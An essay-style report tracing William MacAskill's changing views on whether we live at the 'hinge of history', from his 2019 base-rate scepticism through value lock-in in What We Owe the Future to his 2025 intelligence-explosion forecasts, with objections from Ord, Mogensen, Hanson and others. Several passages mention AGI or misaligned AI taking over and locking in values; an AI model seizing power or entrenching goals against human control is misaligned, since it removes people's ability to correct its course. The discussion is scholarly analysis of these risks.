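# How William MacAskill's view of the hinge of history shifted toward AI and value lock-in

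## The case against living at the hinge of history, 2019 to 2022

In 2019 the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill argued that people alive now are very unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live. MacAskill worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and co-founded effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. By 2025 he was working on the consequences of near-term advanced AI, and he said that his earlier way of reasoning had done worse than the alternatives. This report examines which parts of the 2019 argument he has given up, kept, or left unanswered.

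The argument began as a dispute among longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. On the strong version of longtermism, the value of our actions depends mainly on their long-run effects. Many longtermists also believe that the present is the decisive moment. Their phrase for this comes from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history" and that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries.

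In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill (2019) tried to separate longtermism from the hinge claim, which holds that this is the most influential century ever. His impression was that many longtermists he knew gave the claim a probability above 30%. He put it at 1% or less, and he thought longtermism did not depend on it. So much is at stake that even a small chance of living at such a time could make long-run effects dominate, and a longtermist who finds nothing useful to do today can still save resources for someone who will. He reworked the post as an academic paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), which came out in 2022 as a chapter in a book on Parfit's legacy.

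### Two pictures of a decisive century

Parfit mostly asserted the claim in passing, so MacAskill had to reconstruct the reasons for it. He knew of two views of history that would support the claim.

According to the Time of Perils view, a name MacAskill took from the astronomer Carl Sagan, nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to destroy itself before it had the wisdom not to. Within a few centuries, either wisdom will catch up or people will spread to other planets, and the risk of extinction will fall to a very low level. This fall matters as much to the view as the present danger. If the risk stayed high forever, there would be no long future to protect, and if it rose further, some later period would matter more than ours. People must also be able to reduce the risk with unusually little effort now, because a danger nobody could reduce would have no bearing on what they should do.

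The Value Lock-In view concerns which values survive, rather than whether humanity does. A value lock-in is an event that greatly narrows the range of values held by those in power and makes it very unlikely that their values will later move outside that range. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the best-known version. In it, someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can. The AGI improves itself, perhaps over days or weeks, until it surpasses the rest of humanity combined. Its goals, or the goals of whoever controls it, then determine how every resource in reach is used. MacAskill credited Carl Shulman, another writer on long-run risks, with a more general version, in which the pivotal moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the motivations of the next, whether through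 AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

### What makes a time influential

"Most important time" can mean several things. Talking to Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, a podcast interview, MacAskill separated the idea of a brief moment that settles most of how the future goes from the idea of a moment when longtermist money does the most good. His technical term "influential" belongs to the latter. A time is influential to the degree that a unit of resources can do expected good then if someone spends it directly rather than investing it. (For the unit he suggested, in a footnote, a megajoule of usable energy: grain in the past, oil today, antimatter some day.)

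Influence in this sense depends on knowledge. MacAskill imagined a hunter-gatherer who could shape the whole future of the species but had no way of finding out. Such a person lives at a *pivotal* time, when much about the long-run future gets settled whether or not anyone knows enough to steer it. But the time is not influential, because the hunter-gatherer cannot turn resources into expected good. The same could be true of us. If you have a 60% chance of using some money well and someone in the next century would have an 80% chance, it is better to pass the money on. If using it well is worth 1 and using it badly is worth nothing, this holds even at a loss of up to 0.2 in expected value.

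He chose this definition because it bears on whether to spend now or invest. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return beats the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, the investment's share of that economy grows about sevenfold in that time. Civilisation might last for billions of years, so a longtermist loses almost nothing by waiting two centuries. Unless opportunities today are far better than later ones, the default is to invest. MacAskill counted time spent recruiting other impartial altruists as investment too. He was more cautious about practice, allowing in the 2019 post that even a 0.1% credence in the hinge claim might justify putting significant resources into whatever would be best if it were true.

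### The base-rate argument

The main argument starts from the number of centuries civilisation could last. MacAskill set an outer limit of a trillion years, roughly when the last stars will form, and gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. The expected number of future centuries is then a million, and only one can be the most influential. Later centuries have less future left to affect, so he considered only the first tenth, which gave a prior of 1 in 100,000 that ours is the most influential. He called the calculation very rough and asked for better ones.

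Evidence can raise a low prior, and the Bayes factor measures by how much. It is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and it multiplies the odds. Going from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10, where MacAskill would begin to call a credence significant, takes a factor of about 10,000. He thought a factor of 100 or less was realistic, because we would surely see signs of living at the hinge if we did, but people at other times have seen such signs too. If only one century in the past 10,000 years had given its inhabitants strong-seeming evidence of living at the hinge, the chance of seeing such evidence at other times would be about 1 in 100, and the factor would be about 100. He thought one century was a conservative count, given the births of the great religions, the Reformation, the start of the industrial revolution and the world wars. A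 factor of 100 lifts the probability only to about 1 in 1,000. After weighing some broad reasons for thinking the present unusual, he put his own estimate between 0.1% and 1%, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable".

A low prior alone proves little. Any exact sequence of cards dealt from a shuffled pack had a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet you are right to believe what you see. But if the cards came out in perfect order by suit, you would have good reason to suspect that nobody had shuffled them. MacAskill called a claim of that kind fishy, meaning that a rival explanation, not wildly improbable in itself, would make the same observation likely. For the hinge claim, the rival explanation is bad reasoning. Present events are more salient than distant ones, people who want more done about extinction have a motive to find the risk high, and past alarms over trains, bicycles and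 horse manure give little reason to trust such judgments. MacAskill's chapter adds the example of the Qin dynasty statesman Li Si, who urged his ruler to conquer the feudal lords because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

MacAskill's complaint about the evidence mattered most for what came later. The case for either worldview, he wrote, consisted of informal arguments that were not based on data or, in general, on extrapolated trends or well-understood mechanisms, and few outside critics had examined them closely. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and the hinge claim needed one more than 3,000 times as large. Unlike the number of future centuries, his premise that the evidence was weak depended on what was available in 2019, so new evidence could overturn it. He also defended this premise thinly. He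 argued that Bostrom's arguments could hardly be strong enough even if they seemed compelling, but he did not go through them and show where they fail. A reader who finds them convincing would have to distrust that conviction without learning what is wrong with the arguments.

### How low should the prior be?

Toby Ord, a fellow Oxford philosopher and the author of *The Precipice* (2020), replied in the comments on the 2019 post that the argument depended mostly on its prior, and that the prior was wrong. An early extinction or lock-in rules out later ones, so the chance that the decisive event falls in a given century ought to shrink over time. Ord based his alternative on Laplace's law of succession. If an event has an unknown but constant chance per period and has not happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n*+2). A variant he preferred, the Jeffreys prior,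 gives 1/(2*n*+2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which makes the chance for this century about 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 4,000. Ord then argued for measuring history in lives rather than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by that measure the chance rises to 5% or 2.5%, and quite ordinary evidence could raise it above 10%.

MacAskill felt that "a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat", because Ord had set a prior on whether a lock-in or extinction happens soon, whereas his own question was whether we are the most influential people ever. Laplace's rule goes wrong when applied to superlatives. The first human would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even while expecting billions of successors. If there were exactly three people in all of history, the rule would give them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of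 being the most influential. These add up to 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because one of the three must be the most influential. The answer also depends on the starting point, which could be the origin of our species, of mammals or of the information age.

Ord answered that he would use the rule only where an early occurrence blocks later ones, not for arbitrary superlatives. He also thought MacAskill's prior was too strong, since it implied, before anyone had looked at the evidence, that extinction or lock-in in the next century was almost impossible. But Ord acknowledged that his own prior had an awkward implication, since in its simplest form it gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the event would not already have happened. MacAskill suggested that 2,000 centuries without the event should therefore be strong evidence for a very low chance per century. Ord conceded that, on one way of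 mixing the competing priors, this would reduce or even remove the effect he had claimed.

In a footnote to the chapter, MacAskill called Ord's proposal a red herring. He argued that reasons for expecting early people to have more influence should count as evidence, not as part of the prior. That seems a reasonable way to classify them, but it doesn't settle how much they should count. By then both men had agreed that earlier generations should get more weight than later ones. MacAskill's conclusion would survive if the difference in weight were modest, but not if it were as large as Ord proposed.

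The exchange changed the claim. MacAskill accepted that the comparison should be between people, not centuries, since a crowded century may matter more and still be harder for any one person to influence. The question in the chapter is therefore whether we are among the most influential people ever, say the top million, out of an astronomical number. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior is one in a million trillion, about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. With a hundred trillion it is 1 in 100 million, and the Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 rises to 10 million. He granted that fast growth and life on a single planet make the present unusual, but did not accept that they distinguish our lifetimes from the next few thousand years. He said much the same to Greg Lewis, a commenter who had pointed out that only people our savings could reach matter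 for the decision, perhaps those of the next thousand years. Limiting the comparison to those people makes the claim far less improbable, but it is then harder to explain why the best moment should be now rather than two centuries from now.

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at the same institute, objected in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that this restatement changed the subject. He noted that the new claim assumes a vast future, so anyone who knew it to be true would know that humanity survives and would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. For Parfit, the hinge was exactly the time when survival is uncertain. If the future is instead vast only in expectation, the prior changes a great deal. Let *N* be the number of people to come, in millions. For each possible size *n*, the chance of being in the top million is 1/*n*, so the overall prior is the average of those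 fractions, E(1/*N*). Small futures dominate this average, whereas huge ones dominate one divided by the average population, 1/E(*N*). If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior is at least 1 in 77,000, some thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

The 2019 post had worked from the expected number of centuries, and MacAskill corrected its wording in March 2020 to say that the prior is 1/*n* if civilisation lasts *n* centuries. The increase in the prior that Mogensen pointed out comes entirely from futures that end soon, in which being among the top million people still to come is not very unusual. If humanity does fill the galaxy, the prior is as tiny as before, and MacAskill thought Parfit was committed to the claim that we are extraordinarily influential in that case too. But a donor deciding whether to fund work against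 extinction does not know which future is coming, and so has to take the short ones into account.

### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's other main argument, which needs no prior, is that influence has risen over time, mostly because knowledge has. Knowledge should keep rising, so people to whom we could pass resources will probably be more influential than we are. His example is a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw, had no idea how long humanity might last, and could do nothing about an asteroid. Moral ignorance was worse, in his view. People of that time took slavery and torture for granted, and an altruist among them might well have done harm. We would rather they had saved their money for us. By the same reasoning, our successors may wish that we had saved ours, since we do not know how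 AI will develop, how easily civilisation would recover from a collapse, or how to weigh tiny chances of enormous value.

The moral half of this argument assumes that later generations can come to know better what is good. A Victorian who simply wanted Victorian values to prevail had every reason to act at once rather than enrich descendants with other aims. MacAskill leaned towards moral realism, which allows for this kind of moral progress, and he admitted in the post that the question was crucial.

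Shulman disputed the post's claim that even someone in 1990 lived before people became aware of risks from AI. He replied in the comments that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers had discussed those risks, and that engineered plagues had worried forward-looking people since the early twentieth century. MacAskill gave some ground in the later chapter, where he called the comparison with 1920 or 1970 less clear-cut and said that dangers from new technology were knowable then. More fundamentally, Shulman argued that founding a field such as AI safety achieves much more per person than enlarging it by 1% later, and that extra longtermist money does very little in a world where everyone has good values and good information. Growing knowledge could therefore lower the value of the next unit of resources even as it raises what a whole era can do. Shulman gave smallpox eradication as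 an example of a cheap early opportunity. MacAskill replies in the chapter that altruists of the time could not reliably have identified it beforehand, but this is a weaker reply to Shulman's general principle than to his example.

Mogensen found the trend poorly supported. MacAskill compares the present with various past dates but says little about whether, for example, people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200. If his comparisons succeed, they show that we are the most influential people so far. That is a claim to be special, and MacAskill's own way of setting priors should make him wary of it.

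### Spending, investing and the hinge itself

Both of MacAskill's arguments rely on a distinction between direct spending and investment, and Mogensen could not work out how to draw it. Recruiting impartial altruists counts as investment, but MacAskill's example of something influential a person in 1600 could have done, shaping lasting values through religious institutions, apparently counts as direct spending. One natural rule, that investment means giving up an immediate benefit for a distant one, would make all of longtermists' work investment, because they do nearly everything for distant benefits. There would then be no question of when to spend.

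The trend may also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose that the good achievable by direct spending has risen for centuries, and that the good achievable by investing has risen exactly in step. An altruist in any century would still have had no reason to prefer one to the other. The choice between spending and investing depends on the gap between the two at each date, which the comparison with 1600 does not show. This seems the most damaging of Mogensen's objections, because MacAskill chose his definition to guide that decision.

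Other definitions are not obviously better. In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) examined six from philosophers, futurists and activists and added a decision-theoretic one. They asked whether each definition centres on human agency, bears on decisions and has implications for the use of resources. None fully passed all three tests. They concluded that strong action against existential risks does not require the present to be the unique or most critical moment, and that people would do better to look at specific risks and decisions. MacAskill could accept most of this, since he has said that a low credence in the hinge claim need not rule out such work. His question about timing would remain under any definition, because anyone choosing between spending a fund and letting it grow has to compare now with later.

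## What We Owe the Future, 2022: an unusual time and value lock-in

MacAskill's sceptical chapter and his book for general readers, *What We Owe the Future*, both came out in 2022. In the chapter he denies that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. In the book he writes that "few people who ever live will have as much power" to change the future for the better. Slow academic publishing explains part of the apparent disagreement, since the chapter was mostly written in 2020. But he had not dropped its argument. In an endnote to the book, he cites the chapter and says he was arguing only against our living at *the* most influential time. He thought the case for a "merely" enormously influential time was very strong.

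### Fast growth on a single planet

Longtermism seemed too wild to be true when MacAskill first encountered it. He came to think that it seemed wild because we live in an unusual time, not because its moral premises were wild. The world economy hardly grew for humanity's first 290,000 years. It grew by about 0.1% a year in the farming era, and growth passed 2% a year only in the last century. The economy once took many hundreds of years to double, but its latest doubling took nineteen years.

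This pace cannot last long compared with the millions of years a civilisation might survive. If growth slowed to 2% a year and stayed there for 10,000 years, world output would be 1.02^10,000, or about 10^86, times what it is today. Fewer than 10^67 atoms lie within 10,000 light years of Earth, the farthest anyone could travel in that time, so each atom would have to yield about 10^19 times the present output of the entire world (p. 27). Since that seems impossible, change this rapid can last a few thousand years at most, and we live during it. Technologies that could alter all of later history, such as engineered pathogens and advanced AI, arrive unusually often in such a period.

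People are also unusually connected. Two thousand years ago the Roman Empire and Han China each held up to 30% of the world's population, and they barely knew of each other. Today a message can reach almost anyone immediately. If humanity spreads to other stars, distance will divide it again, because even settlers at the nearest one would wait almost nine years for a reply from Earth. For now, a small group can influence all of civilisation. MacAskill compares civilisation to a giant ball rolling over rugged ground. While the ball is still moving, a small push can change which valley it comes to rest in.

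MacAskill had already granted both points in section 12.6 of the chapter. He gives the same figure of 10^19 per atom and credits the argument to the economist Robin Hanson, who later criticised the book. He calls rapid growth the strongest reason for thinking our time unusually influential. He says that living on one planet should also make us much more inclined to accept the hinge claim, mainly because a given amount of resources is a larger share of a small civilisation's total than of a vast one's.

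He then adds two caveats. First, neither point, again, favours this century over the next few millennia. Humanity may stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and even a civilisation spread across the solar system could exchange messages within hours. Fast growth might also continue for some time. Second, rapid change makes long-term plans harder. In a stable world where most people think only of the short term, patient altruists could take on good long-term projects that everyone else had neglected. They lose that advantage when technology keeps changing the world unpredictably. The rolling ball illustrates this problem as well as the opportunity, since it is hard to tell where a push will lead on rugged ground.

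The first caveat is weaker than it looks. MacAskill reasons that if you think there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth, you should give at least a 10% chance to its falling in our 10,000 years. Divided evenly among a hundred centuries, that gives ours 0.1%, the bottom of his 2019 range. But 10,000 years is an upper limit on how long fast growth could last, and he expected it to end much sooner. In an endnote to the book (p. 274), he gave a 35% chance that growth stagnates this century, which he considered the most likely course, and a 30% chance that it becomes faster than exponential. If growth stagnates, ours is one of only three or four centuries of rapid change, unless growth later restarts. If it accelerates, much of the remaining invention may happen before 2100. In both cases the growth argument favours this century over most later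 ones.

The chapter itself has a version of the same problem. To show that humanity may stay on one planet for a very long time, MacAskill cites evidence that growth is slowing and may even turn negative by the end of the century. This evidence weakens the argument from living on a single planet but strengthens the argument from growth, because it implies a shorter period of fast growth.

### Molten glass

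An unusual time matters more if what people do in it lasts. MacAskill judges the long-run worth of an outcome by multiplying its significance (how much value it adds while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (how far it depended on particular actions, and how long the world would otherwise have gone without it). His example is the extinction of the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo, about 12,000 years ago. The extinction will persist until the end of the universe, but it was probably not very contingent, because if one group of hunters had spared the last glyptodonts, another would have killed them.

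MacAskill thinks values can be both persistent and contingent. He compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools and sets (p. 6). He calls this pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity" (p. 43). For example, the drafters of the United States Constitution wrote it in 116 days, and Americans amended it eleven times in its first six years but only once in the last fifty.

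His example from the history of values is ancient China during the Hundred Schools of Thought. Confucians taught self-cultivation, obedience and special loyalty to family and rulers; their legal principles made it a serious crime for a son to beat his father, but not for a father to beat his son. Legalists wanted heavy punishments and a strong army. Daoists distrusted rigid social norms. Mohists condemned luxury and nepotism, and some formed armed bands to defend weak cities. Any of several schools might have prevailed, but Confucianism did, and by the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, Chinese philosophical culture had become much harder to change. MacAskill still finds distinctively Confucian views in what people in countries shaped by Confucianism consider important in life and how they expect their children to behave. He believes the whole world is now in its own Hundred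 Schools period, with many moral outlooks competing and none yet victorious (p. 79).

Asterisk magazine's review of *What We Owe The Future* describes the book as "satisfied at times with an existence proof", and the Chinese case is an example. It shows that a contest between philosophies can have effects for thousands of years, but leaves open whether a Confucian or a Mohist could have foreseen or steered those effects, which is what matters for influence in the chapter's sense.

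AI is the book's main candidate for ending the present contest. Writing let ideas influence societies for thousands of years, and MacAskill thinks AI could extend that to millions (p. 79). Unlike people, who die, an AGI could copy itself indefinitely, and an ideology that governed the whole world would have no rival cultures to displace it.

### How soon he expected AGI

MacAskill puts the chance of AGI within the next fifty years at "no lower than 10%" (p. 91), but his real estimate was probably a good deal higher. The 30% chance he gives in an endnote to accelerating growth this century is a better guide, since he names advances in AI as a possible cause. In the same endnote, he puts the chance that AI systems with the wrong goals take over this century at about 3%.

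In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Will MacAskill*, an interview from shortly before publication, he also put the chance of lock-in, with some ideology gaining lasting control of the world this century, at "10% or something". The two risks may overlap, and the lock-in figure was offhand, but he seems to have worried more about people using AI to make their own values permanent than about AI seizing power for itself.

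He also told the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, that many people he respected expected AGI to bring extremely rapid technological progress within ten or twenty years. If they were right, there would be little point in broad efforts to improve society's values, which take a long time to have an effect. But he thought there was a substantial probability that no such turning point would arrive this century, in which case those efforts could do a lot of good.

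### Two routes to fixed values

Hanson reviewed the book the day it came out. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he agreed with most of it but objected that MacAskill conflates two quite different ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with stable values might take over the world and suppress all deviation, or competition might continue with nobody in charge until the fittest values had become the most common.

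Hanson doubted the takeover route. He argued that immortality doesn't give anyone the power to take over, since it is easy to imagine competing immortals. It doesn't keep values stable either. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change, and software degrades without constant upkeep. Only Bostrom's story, of those in the book, seemed to him even remotely capable of producing a permanent takeover, and he had long been sceptical of it.

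Hanson also objected to MacAskill's remedy. MacAskill hopes for a "long reflection", a stable period, perhaps of many centuries, in which people work out what a good society would be before they do anything irreversible. He also suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one firm from dominating a market. Hanson replied that any body strong enough to enforce such rules could itself impose the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

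MacAskill connects the two routes, so I would not call them a simple confusion. A culture that defeats its rivals, most likely by conquest, then faces much less pressure to change, so competition can end in takeover. But Hanson is right that the remedies conflict. Rival powers protect against takeover, while limiting what competition does to values requires some authority over the rivals. MacAskill recognised part of this difficulty. He writes of a "lock-in paradox", in which we must fix some institutions to keep values open, and in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview he called global integration double-sided. There he favoured strong treaties on a few shared problems, such as climate change and new weapons of mass destruction, without a powerful world government. Patel pointed out that central authorities tend to gain power over time whatever their constitutions say, as in the United States and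 the European Union. MacAskill granted that this could be a worry, depending on the culture behind the authority.

### Is the glass still hot?

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) disputed the premise that society is plastic. He objected that MacAskill offers no measure of plasticity and undermines the claim by writing of the world's "homogeneity" (p. 96) and a "single global culture" (p. 158). Schliesser also noted that historians call the age of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period, because many philosophies flourished while no empire ruled China. He argued that anyone who wants values to stay open should therefore study the institutions that prevent empire and sustain diversity, whereas MacAskill looks mainly to technology. Writing, after all, greatly increased the variety of ideas.

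MacAskill had given Patel two reasons for thinking that the present is plastic. The first was that people with very different moral views can now argue with one another across the whole world, and any of several views might prevail. The second was that this openness could plausibly end within decades. The second reason shows why plasticity would be valuable, but it is not evidence that we have it. The first is better, and it partly answers the charge of inconsistency, because a connected world may hold fewer moral outlooks than the world of 1500 and still give each a better chance of spreading everywhere. Even so, Schliesser's request for a measure of plasticity seems fair. Without one, it is hard to tell whether moral views are still open to change or have largely settled on the values of rich modern societies.

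Two of Schliesser's other objections are less persuasive. He argued that lock-in through AGI depends on the great powers first making peace, because in the scenario from a paper MacAskill cites, most of them agree to set up a permanent institution. Such an agreement is one possible route to lock-in, but MacAskill thought conquest was more likely. Schliesser also asked why the economic value of each atom could not keep rising. It could rise a great deal, but the growth argument fails only if one atom can be worth ten million trillion times as much as today's world economy. MacAskill does admit, in a footnote to the chapter, that comparing economic power over such long periods raises serious problems.

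### An era and the people alive in it

The book and the chapter do not formally contradict each other, because the book's claim is about an era and the chapter's is about the people alive now. Suppose that everyone born in the next few thousand years, perhaps a trillion people, has as much power over the future as we do, and that a trillion trillion less powerful people follow them. Then few of the people who ever live would have as much power as we do, as MacAskill writes in the book. But we would have no special reason to think that we are among the million most powerful, which is the claim he denies in the chapter.

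The endnote's distinction helps much less in practice, for reasons MacAskill gives in the chapter. There he considers and rejects the reply that we live "merely" at an enormously influential time. If a later time is more influential still, altruists should pass their resources on to it. And anyone who finds the hinge claim too improbable has to reject Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's story of AGI as well. Yet in the book he relies on the reply he had rejected. He might say that much of the book's purpose is to persuade people of longtermism, which counts as investment in his scheme. But he also urges direct work, on clean energy for example, and for that work the question of timing remains open.

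His own probabilities make the tension worse. He told Patel there was roughly a 10% chance of lasting ideological control this century, but in 2019 he had put the chance that this is the most influential century at 1% or less. Both can be true only if, given such control, the chance that this century is the most influential is at most one in ten. That is hard to believe, because people born after a lock-in could do little to change the prevailing values, and MacAskill thought people in the past had less influence than we do. His best reply is that this century is pivotal but not influential because the people living in it know too little to steer it, though that conflicts with the book's aim of persuading readers that they can.

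## March 2025: the intelligence explosion and MacAskill's change of mind

By March 2025 MacAskill took seriously the possibility that human-level AI could arrive within three to five years. In his 2022 book he had said only that the chance of AGI within fifty years was at least 10%. He had also moved his research to what he called "AGI preparedness", and explained why to Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He was more inclined to believe in an intelligence explosion than in that timeline. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability, driven largely by AI taking over AI research. His view of the danger from AI itself had changed less. He put the existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, a range that includes the book's 3% for an AI takeover this century.

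### Two ways of predicting

Wiblin asked what MacAskill now made of his scepticism about the hinge of history. MacAskill contrasted an outside view, drawn from base rates and long-run trends, with an inside view, drawn from the particular mechanisms at work. On the outside view, it would be an extraordinary coincidence to live at the crucial moment, and technology has advanced steadily for a century, so we should expect more of the same. On the inside view, rapid growth in something still small can show that the larger trend is about to break. In early 2020, for example, few people had the coronavirus, but anyone who took its exponential growth seriously could see that the world was about to change.

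MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally comparing the two approaches since he wrote the sceptical piece. He said the inside view, especially as practised by some people in his own community, had "consistently had the right answer". His examples were the pandemic, the arrival date of the vaccine, solar power, and AI progress from training with ever more computing power. Some of these people had bet money on their views and earned far more than the market.

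This is weak evidence. MacAskill wished he had run the test more formally, and he dated the post to 2017, although it is from 2019. Without a list of predictions written down in advance, nobody can tell how many inside-view forecasts failed or whether he picked out the good forecasters afterwards. He also volunteered that superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, do not share many of his new views.

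The programme headed this part of the conversation "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". MacAskill's own claim was narrower. He said he had really changed his view on AI timelines, and he thought one way of reasoning had predicted better than the other. In that answer he did not say that we are the most influential people ever or take back his argument that influence grows with knowledge. He did say he had been "proved wrong" about the 2012 and 2013 seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he had expected to have little impact.

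Still, the track record has some bearing on the base-rate argument. In 2019 MacAskill suggested that people might believe they live at the hinge because of bad reasoning, and Wiblin pointed out that people adopt the outside view because they worry about falling for arguments that only sound good. If the people making those arguments are often right when others are complacent, bad reasoning becomes a less likely explanation. But the successful forecasts were about measurable things and were confirmed within months or years. We won't learn that quickly how our influence compares with that of people living thousands of years from now.

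His other reason for changing his mind was better evidence about AI. Models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had documented the growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. He also had an argument that the next five to ten years are special. AI is going from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, and this can happen only once, because investment in it cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever. The coming decade should therefore bring more progress towards AGI than any other. In his sceptical chapter, MacAskill had objected that the reasons for thinking our time unusual applied equally to the next few thousand years. This argument avoids that objection because it applies to a particular decade. It also implies that AGI may take much longer if it has not arrived by the time investment levels off.

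### A century in a decade

MacAskill set out the case for rapid change in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at the research centre Forethought. They argue that in less than ten years, AI will probably drive as much technological progress as we would expect over the next century at the pace of the last hundred years.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates the growth of AI research effort by multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. A million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, cost $20 in late 2022 and about $0.04 for a better model less than three years later. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends could support 25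 times as many AI researchers each year. The paper treats this as a minimum because developers can also use the gains to make each AI smarter.

They call this growth 600 times faster than the growth of human effort because they compare an increase of 2,400% a year with one of 4%. The ratio of doubling times is lower but still about 80, since AI effort would double in under three months and human effort takes almost eighteen years.

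None of this changes the total much while AI does only a small share of research. It starts to matter once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, which the paper calls parity. One version of the paper calls parity with the best human researchers "fairly likely" in the coming years, and another says in the coming decade or two. The paper cites test scores from early 2025, when the best models beat PhD-level experts on a set of science questions and matched specialists on machine-learning problems with time limits of up to about four hours. Those scores are now out of date and mainly show what evidence MacAskill had at the time.

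More researchers do not bring proportionally more progress. They duplicate one another's work, and the easy discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here *S* is total research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 reflects duplicated work, so a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only about thirtyfold. The exponent 2.4 reflects how new ideas become harder to find. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

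Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires ten times that rate. Research effort would first have to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), about 21.5, and then grow by 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by about 29, so the total increase is roughly 600-fold. If effort instead rose smoothly from its present level, it would have to double about every year, for a total increase of roughly 1,000-fold.

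MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. In their conservative case, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI reaches parity, and other improvements slow by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or 10^7 times over the decade, which is enough for more than three hundred years of progress in their model. In their aggressive case, research effort grows 10^14 times over the decade.

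The conservative case does not assume that AI speeds up its own improvement. For a software feedback loop to sustain itself, each doubling of research effort must at least double the performance of AI software; otherwise progress surges and then fades. The paper puts the odds of an accelerating loop at about even. MacAskill was more confident of an industrial loop, in which robots and AI build factories that build more factories. Two factories make twice as much as one, so if the AIs they produce improve the next factories even slightly, growth accelerates. He told 80,000 Hours that a century of progress in a decade was a "lowball" and that a thousand years of progress in a decade was possible.

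### Waiting for experiments

Research also takes equipment, physical work and time. Adding analysts does not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a version of this objection that they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. As AI researchers multiply, they first take on the tasks that can be done in parallel. More and more of the remaining work then consists of experiments that must be done one after another, and progress might rise only with the logarithm of research effort. In that case, a 10^7-fold increase in effort would raise the growth rate of technology from 1.5% a year to 19.6%. That is only a little above the 15% needed to fit a century of progress into a decade, and this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that, on this model, the case for that pace of progress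 "no longer seems clear".

The problem is worse than they suggest, because growth would reach 19.6% only at the end of the decade, after the full increase in effort. If effort rose by the same factor every year, growth would average about 10.5%, giving roughly seventy years of progress rather than a hundred.

They reply in the main text that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest one. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if particle physics did not. In fields that need experiments, AI could reuse old data, run simulations, and apply the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the most informative tests. Companies would also have strong incentives to build more laboratories and eventually staff them with robots. They cautiously assume that physical limits raise the required increase in effort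 from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Their conservative case is still a thousand times larger than that. A later sentence puts the low end of their forecast at ten billion-fold, which does not match the 10^7 in their own table, but either figure supports the conclusion. They judge a century of progress in a decade more likely than not.

Multiplying the requirement by ten does not answer Trammell's objection, because that works only if more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. In the logarithmic model, another tenfold increase in effort adds only about 2.6 percentage points to growth. The reply about averages is better, but it changes what they are forecasting, because a century of progress concentrated in mathematics and software would not bring a century of new medicines or weapons. The difference may not matter much for their practical purposes, though, since institutions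 that could not cope with a hundred years of change in ten would probably also struggle with seventy.

When Wiblin asked for counterarguments, MacAskill thought the strongest case for a slowdown was social. Scientists have been able to clone humans for some time, but the world has decided against it. After a global outcry, China jailed He Jiankui, who had produced genetically engineered twins. Governments might restrain AI in the same way, perhaps through many small regulations instead of one ban. But MacAskill expected that pressure to go ahead would grow as the technology made rapid growth easier and more countries gained access to it, so he saw social restraint as a reason to expect a delay. The paper's forecast assumes that the world does not agree to slow down.

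### How the forecasts looked in late 2026

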